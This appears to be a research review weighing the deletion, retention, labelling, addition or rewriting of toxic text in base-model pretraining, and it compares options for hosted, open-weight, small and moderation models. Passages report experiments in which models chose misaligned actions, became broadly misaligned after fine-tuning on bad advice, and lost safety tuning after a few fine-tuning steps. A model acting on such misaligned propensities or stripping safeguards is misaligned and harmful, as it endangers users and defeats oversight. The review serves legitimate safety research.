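The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action after identical SFT and DPO, under three system prompts. The third model saw examples of misaligned AI throughout pretraining.

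| Model | Base model | No system prompt | "You are an AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Unfiltered, with misaligned examples | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |

With the "AI assistant" prompt, post-training shrank the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from 13.8 points to 9.6, so about 70% of it remained. Without a system prompt, the gap fell to 4.1 points, but that comparison is less direct because the base models' prompts had told them that they were AI systems. The gap largely disappeared only when the researchers also added examples of well-behaved AI to both corpora. It then fell from five points in the base models to less than two in the post-trained models with the "AI assistant" prompt. With no system prompt, the filtered model did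 slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

Filtering can therefore reduce a propensity, and much of the reduction can survive post-training. This counts against a strict distinction in which filtering works only for knowledge. However, the filter removed the whole subject of AI, including neutral articles, so part of its effect may come from the model knowing less about what AI systems are supposed to do. On personality tests, the filtered base model's answers were closer to random, which the researchers also attribute to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

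The model trained with misaligned examples improved after post-training, which supports the exposure argument, and it ended up best with all three system prompts. Heavy exposure thus gave the best result, filtering the second best and ordinary web text the worst. If toxicity followed the same pattern, the 4chan experiment would be consistent with the filtering results of Welbl and colleagues. But the ranking comes from single training runs, and unlike most abusive posts, the synthetic documents explain why the AI system acted as it did.

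The researchers also trained the models further after post-training. Training on 728 million tokens of harmless programming examples and multiple-choice questions left each model's misalignment rate close to its previous level. However, fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice made the unfiltered, filtered and both example-enriched models broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mixture consistently gave better protection. A harmful propensity was easy to induce regardless of the pretraining mixture, as O'Brien and colleagues would expect.

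Two studies of fine-tuning suggest that propensities are also hard to filter because traces of them can remain in the rest of the data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained student models under the guidance of a misaligned teacher and discarded any misaligned text the students wrote. The Llama student gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time with this filter and 39.3% without it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that removing harmful actions from training data for AI agents did not remove the misaligned tendency. Its researchers suspect that traces of the tendency were spread through the remaining data. In both studies, though, another model guided the training or wrote the data, so even harmless examples could carry its tendencies. Abuse on the web comes from many unrelated authors, so deleting it may leave fewer such traces.

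### How firm the boundary is

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence and similarly concluded that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering gives more durable protection, while filtering for toxicity or compliance does not. O'Brien and Casper also led the biology experiments, so this is not independent confirmation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

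However, Casper and colleagues also say that filtering does not give durable protection against niche scientific topics. This fits poorly with the original proposal, since niche facts are precise and come from few documents, and filtering was supposed to work under those conditions. The breadth of the missing knowledge may matter more than its precision, because an attacker may need only a few documents to teach a model a topic it could have learned from a few documents in pretraining.

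Two sets of experiments on different domains provide good support for the claim that filtering has lasting effects for broad technical subjects. The evidence that filtering offers little lasting protection against compliance with harmful requests comes mainly from small models. The idea that exposure helps with propensities but not with knowledge remains a conjecture. Testing it would require varying the exposure to both kinds of text and then applying the same control methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pretraining data methods as strong safeguards against both harmful capabilities and propensities, but those methods include adding good examples as well as removing bad ones.

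### Abuse that depends on specific knowledge

Some toxic language depends on facts that a model may have learned from only a few documents. None of these experiments tested such cases, but their results suggest what might happen.

Extremist codes are one example. Neo-Nazis use "88" to mean "Heil Hitler", but the same number appears in birth years, prices and descriptions of pianos. A filter that removed every explanation of the code could keep a model from learning what it means. The model would then be less likely to use the code deliberately, but also less able to recognise it in a user's message, which would contain no unfamiliar word to signal a hidden meaning. The filter would offer little protection, because a user could explain the code in one sentence, and the biology models were able to use information from their prompts in this way. A moderator could likewise give the model a list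 of current codes.

Slurs in a language with little text online are a harder case. If a filter removed them all, the model couldn't produce them, however hostile it was, but teaching it a short list of words would be easy. The model would also have trouble recognising the slurs as abusive, because most other words in the language would be unfamiliar too. The medical probes had similar trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. In practice, the filter would probably miss many of the slurs, since toxicity classifiers cover few languages. Even removing every document in the language might not stop the model from learning them. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

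Exposure to toxic text might help more with rare slurs than with common English insults, which appear often even in filtered text. But a few unlabelled examples may not teach the model that a word is a slur. A dictionary entry that explains the word and whom it offends would convey this more directly than an abusive post.

Harassment tactics, such as organising hundreds of false complaints to get someone's account suspended, involve both knowledge and propensity. The instructions can be polite, so a toxicity filter would miss them. A topic filter might remove detailed guides, but a capable model could work out much of the plan from what it knows about complaint systems and group chats. Casper and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with hacking, where harmful skills are closely tied to those needed for defence. Removing what a model knows about complaint systems and group chats would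 make it less useful to people trying to protect themselves from harassment, so developers would have to rely mainly on teaching it when to refuse.

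## What to do with toxic text when building a base model

A developer can delete toxic text, keep whatever the web contains, add more of it, label it or rewrite it. The case for adding it depends on five premises: nobody uses the base model without detoxifying it first, detoxification works better after exposure, users cannot undo it, small experiments can find the right amount of toxic text, and the loss of capability is acceptable.

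### Not filtering and adding are different proposals

Li and colleagues added 4chan posts to C4, which its creators had already filtered, so they did not test what happens when a developer stops filtering.

Web text contains some toxicity even after ordinary filtering. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, most developers use simple filters, such as lists of websites and swear words, that remove little harmful text. *What's In My Big Data?* counted about 158,000 expressions offensive to minorities still in C4. Minder and colleagues scored a sample of the corpus behind Olmo 3 and found that 5.5% of its tokens were in documents rated harmful, though their classifier flags too much.

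The mixture with 10% 4chan posts was only about 4% toxic, including the small amount of toxic text in C4, if toxic posts are of average length. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020), which published the posts, reports that Perspective scored 37% of those with text above 0.5. Gehman and colleagues found nearly the same share of toxic text, 4.3%, in GPT-2's training data. The comparison is rough because one figure counts short posts and the other whole documents.

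Unfiltered web text differs from the 10% mixture more in the kind of toxic text than in the amount. More than half of the Common Crawl pages that Mendu and colleagues classed as toxic were sexual, and only about one in twenty fell under hate and violence. In the 10% mixture, most of the toxic text was abuse from one political forum. An unfiltered web corpus may therefore do much less to teach a model to recognise insults and hatred, even if its total share of toxic text is similar.

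### Nobody uses the base model untreated

Recent practice supports this premise. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an updated family of open multilingual models, describes five stages of post-training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one copy of a base model for safety and another for tasks such as coding, then merging their abilities.

However, open developers often publish their base models as well, and a company may fine-tune one for a narrow task without any safety data. Suppose a share q of a model's use bypasses detoxification. Let G be the exposed model's advantage after treatment, in points of toxicity, and L its disadvantage before treatment. Exposure lowers average toxicity only if

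(1 − q)G > qL, or q < G / (G + L)

For DPO on RealToxicityPrompts, G is 29.67 − 13.02 = 16.65 and L is 46.08 − 31.15 = 14.93, so exposure pays if less than 53% of use bypasses the treatment. The same calculation for other results from the 4chan experiment gives these limits:

| Treatment | Limit on ToxiGen | Limit on RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17% | 13% |
| Prompt | 27% | 29% |
| Weak steering | 71% | 24% |
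| DPO | 58% | 53% |

These limits leave out small differences in capability and give a point of toxicity the same weight wherever it occurs. A developer can also keep q low by releasing only the treated model, though researchers would then lose access to the base model.

### The treatment works better after exposure

The table also shows that how much untreated use is acceptable depends on the treatment. The amount is small with SFT, which gave the exposed model almost no advantage, and large with DPO. *Apertus 1.5* includes DPO among its stages. Beam's safety training consists of SFT and reinforcement learning, followed by distillation, in which the final model learns from the two specialised copies. The 4chan experiment did not test reinforcement learning or distillation.

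Beam's safety training also targets compliance instead. During reinforcement learning, a judge rewards the model for refusing or redirecting harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The exposed Olmo model showed no clear advantage in compliance.

The DPO result came from general preference data, not from pairs chosen to reduce toxicity. Developers commonly train on general preferences anyway, so if exposure to toxic text makes that training reduce toxicity as a side effect, they benefit without building a special dataset.

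A developer who relies on an output filter has less reason to add toxic text, since Welbl and colleagues got their best results by combining such a filter with clean pretraining data. Developers therefore need to test the effect of exposure to toxic text with the post-training and safeguards the final model will have.

### Users cannot undo the treatment

O'Brien and colleagues call the freedom to modify open models the defining challenge for keeping those models safe. They report that a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards. DPO leaves a model's toxic vectors nearly unchanged, so fine-tuning can probably undo detoxification too.

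The limits in the table also apply to further training. If it removes the same share of both models' detoxification, the exposed model stays ahead on RealToxicityPrompts after DPO only while that share is below 53%. Sepahvand and colleagues found that ten toxic examples removed 46% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium and 25% in Gemma-2B. After DPO, a 46% loss would leave the exposed model slightly ahead and a 25% loss would leave it comfortably ahead, but either would eliminate its advantage after SFT. Safety tuning can wear off even faster, as it did in Maini and colleagues' standard model after harmless mathematics training.

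Filtering does not prevent deliberate misuse either, since a few examples may be enough to make a filtered model abusive. Someone who wants an abusive model can also use a different one. Reflection AI judges its releases by the risk they add to that of existing open models. The premise matters more for customers who fine-tune on harmless data and do not notice that toxicity has returned.

A developer's own training can have a similar effect. Reinforcement learning raised the Beam safety model's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms, and distillation then lowered it by 4.4%. The developer measured this change before release, but a customer might not.

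### Small experiments can find the right amount

Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best amount of toxic text for their own models by experiment. Developers commonly choose training data this way. The *Apertus* developers, for example, used models with 1.5 billion parameters to compare data mixtures for later stages of pretraining their much larger models.

The 10% mixture contained about two billion tokens of 4chan posts, and it is unclear whether a larger run should match that number or the 10% share. For Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, matching the number would mean 0.03% of the corpus, while matching the share would take 590 billion tokens. The published collection has about 135 million posts, which would have to average more than 4,000 tokens each to supply that much text. Forum posts are far shorter, so a developer would have to repeat them many times or find other sources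 of toxic text.

Reflection AI tests such repetition by trying each change on a series of models of increasing size. It reduces the data available to the smaller models, so that every model repeats its data about as often as the final model will. It found little signal in models with fewer than half a billion active parameters (those used for any one token). But its main measure is loss on held-out text, so to find the best amount of toxic text, a developer would also have to post-train each model and then measure its toxicity.

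Even careful small tests can mislead. *Apertus 1.5* doubled the learning rate for its eight-billion-parameter model based on small experiments, but the choice did not transfer. The developers discarded that run, which also had missing training data. Minder and colleagues found that the benefit from early comments in moral dilemmas was about four points in their smaller model and 19 in the larger one, which had also trained on five times as much text. By contrast, Coalson and colleagues found that a model with 7.5 times fewer parameters could identify harmful training text for a billion-parameter model. Their finding helps a developer decide which text to treat, but not how much to include.

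A developer who is unsure could filter out toxic text first and add it later. Rathi and Radford suggest that this approach would be reasonably efficient for knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses. It may not work for toxicity, since the models in *Alignment Pretraining* that saw misaligned examples only late in training ended up worse than models that saw none.

### The capability cost is acceptable

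With prompting and DPO, the exposed Olmo model lost little or no more capability than the clean one. The difference was larger with strong steering, so this premise also depends on the detoxification method.

With a fixed training budget, adding toxic text leaves less room for other text. Li and colleagues found no loss on MMLU after adding 4chan posts, but all their models scored only a few points above guessing. A larger model might lose more if toxic text replaced a tenth of its mathematics or code. The loss could be smaller if the toxic text replaced repeated material. Beam, for example, was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones, although its developers deliberately repeated text they considered valuable.

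Filtering can also remove useful text, and how much depends on the filter. Reflection AI found that standard quality filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the technical web text in its final corpus, so it filtered each subject separately. Those filters do not target toxicity, but a toxicity filter with one threshold for every kind of text could also remove a lot of useful text.

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but answered only 81.5% of harmless ones. Exposure to toxic text could reduce unnecessary refusals if it helped a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the 4chan experiment did not measure this. Increasing a model's size may also reduce them. When Reflection AI enlarged an early version of its safety model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, unnecessary refusals fell by 48.7%.

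### How the options compare in four cases

The best option depends on who controls the model and what it is for:

| Case | Delete | Keep | Add | Label | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted assistant | Good with an output filter | Reasonable default | Only after tests | Best supported | Good but costly |
| Downloadable weights | Good if the filter is mild | Riskier | Worst | Weak without the tag | Best if affordable |
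| Small model, little post-training | Best if users control the prompt | Riskier | Worst | Best if the developer controls the prompt | Good if the text already exists |
| Content moderation | Worst | Good | Promising | Promising | Poor |

Developers can also combine options. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests adding good examples, putting discussions of bad behaviour in context and deleting only selected harmful text.

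### A hosted assistant

A company that hosts its own assistant controls the weights, the prompt and the output filter. For that company, the case for keeping toxic text in the pretraining data therefore depends mainly on whether its detoxification method works better on a model that has seen such text.

Labelling has the best support because the company can put the tag for non-toxic text in every prompt, and tagged models were about half as toxic as filtered ones even before post-training. Keeping ordinary web text with a light filter is simpler than labelling. Adding abusive text makes sense only if the company's own tests show lower toxicity after its full post-training, at equal capability. Rewriting toxic text may preserve much of the content, but it takes more computation than labelling. If customers can fine-tune the assistant, the company should repeat the tests after fine-tuning it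 on harmless data.

### A model with downloadable weights

The case for keeping toxic text in pretraining depends on users being unable to undo the later detoxification, but users of a base model can undo it. Because later training can reverse safeguards, the *Apertus* developers removed the 5% of web documents rated most toxic in each of nine languages, and left resistance to jailbreaks to whoever runs the model. Reflection AI also filtered harmful text from Beam's corpus before applying its safety training.

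Filtering may have made the Apertus models worse at recognising subtle prejudice. After post-training, they classified 80.2% and 70.3% of ToxiGen statements correctly, while the report's seven models with open weights but unpublished training data scored 84.0% to 87.4%. The filter cannot be the only reason, since the two Apertus models' scores differ by ten points.

Rewriting toxic text is the most promising option because its effect does not depend on a prompt and partly survived fine-tuning on harmless data. That evidence concerns compliance rather than toxicity, so a mild filter is safer for developers who cannot test rewriting on toxicity. Labels protect less because users can omit the good tag or choose the bad one. Adding 4chan posts is the worst option because users who remove the later detoxification would have a more toxic model than if the developer had added none.

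### A small model with little post-training

The decision depends on the assumption that nobody uses the base model untreated. A one-billion-parameter model that runs on a phone after a short round of SFT meets that assumption only nominally, because SFT barely changed which Olmo model was less toxic. Small models also recognise toxicity poorly, which weakens methods that rely on that ability.

If the developer writes the prompts, labelling is attractive because tags worked in a model with only 357 million parameters and no post-training. If users write the prompts, a mild filter is more dependable. Rewriting a corpus with a much larger model could take a lot of compute compared with training the small model, but the developer could use text that others have already rewritten.

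### A model for content moderation

A moderation model classifies text written by others, so the developer needs it to recognise abuse, and its own tendency to write abuse hardly matters. In the 4chan experiment, recognition kept improving up to 25%, the largest share of 4chan text tested, so the best share for a moderation model may be well above the best share for an assistant.

Deleting toxic text removes useful examples, and rewriting it removes the wording the model has to recognise, so keeping or adding toxic text makes more sense. Labels could help the model learn which text is toxic, but the evidence that they improve recognition is mixed.

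The choice may matter less with enough labelled examples in fine-tuning. Mendu and colleagues fine-tuned several models on about 253,000 web pages to detect five kinds of harm. HateBERT, which had already received extra training on hate speech, reached an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.82 and 0.83 for two general models given the same length of text. However, the models also differ in other ways, and most of the harms were not hate speech. Exposure to toxic text may help moderators more when they have few labelled examples or must catch the deliberately difficult cases on which filtered models did worst.
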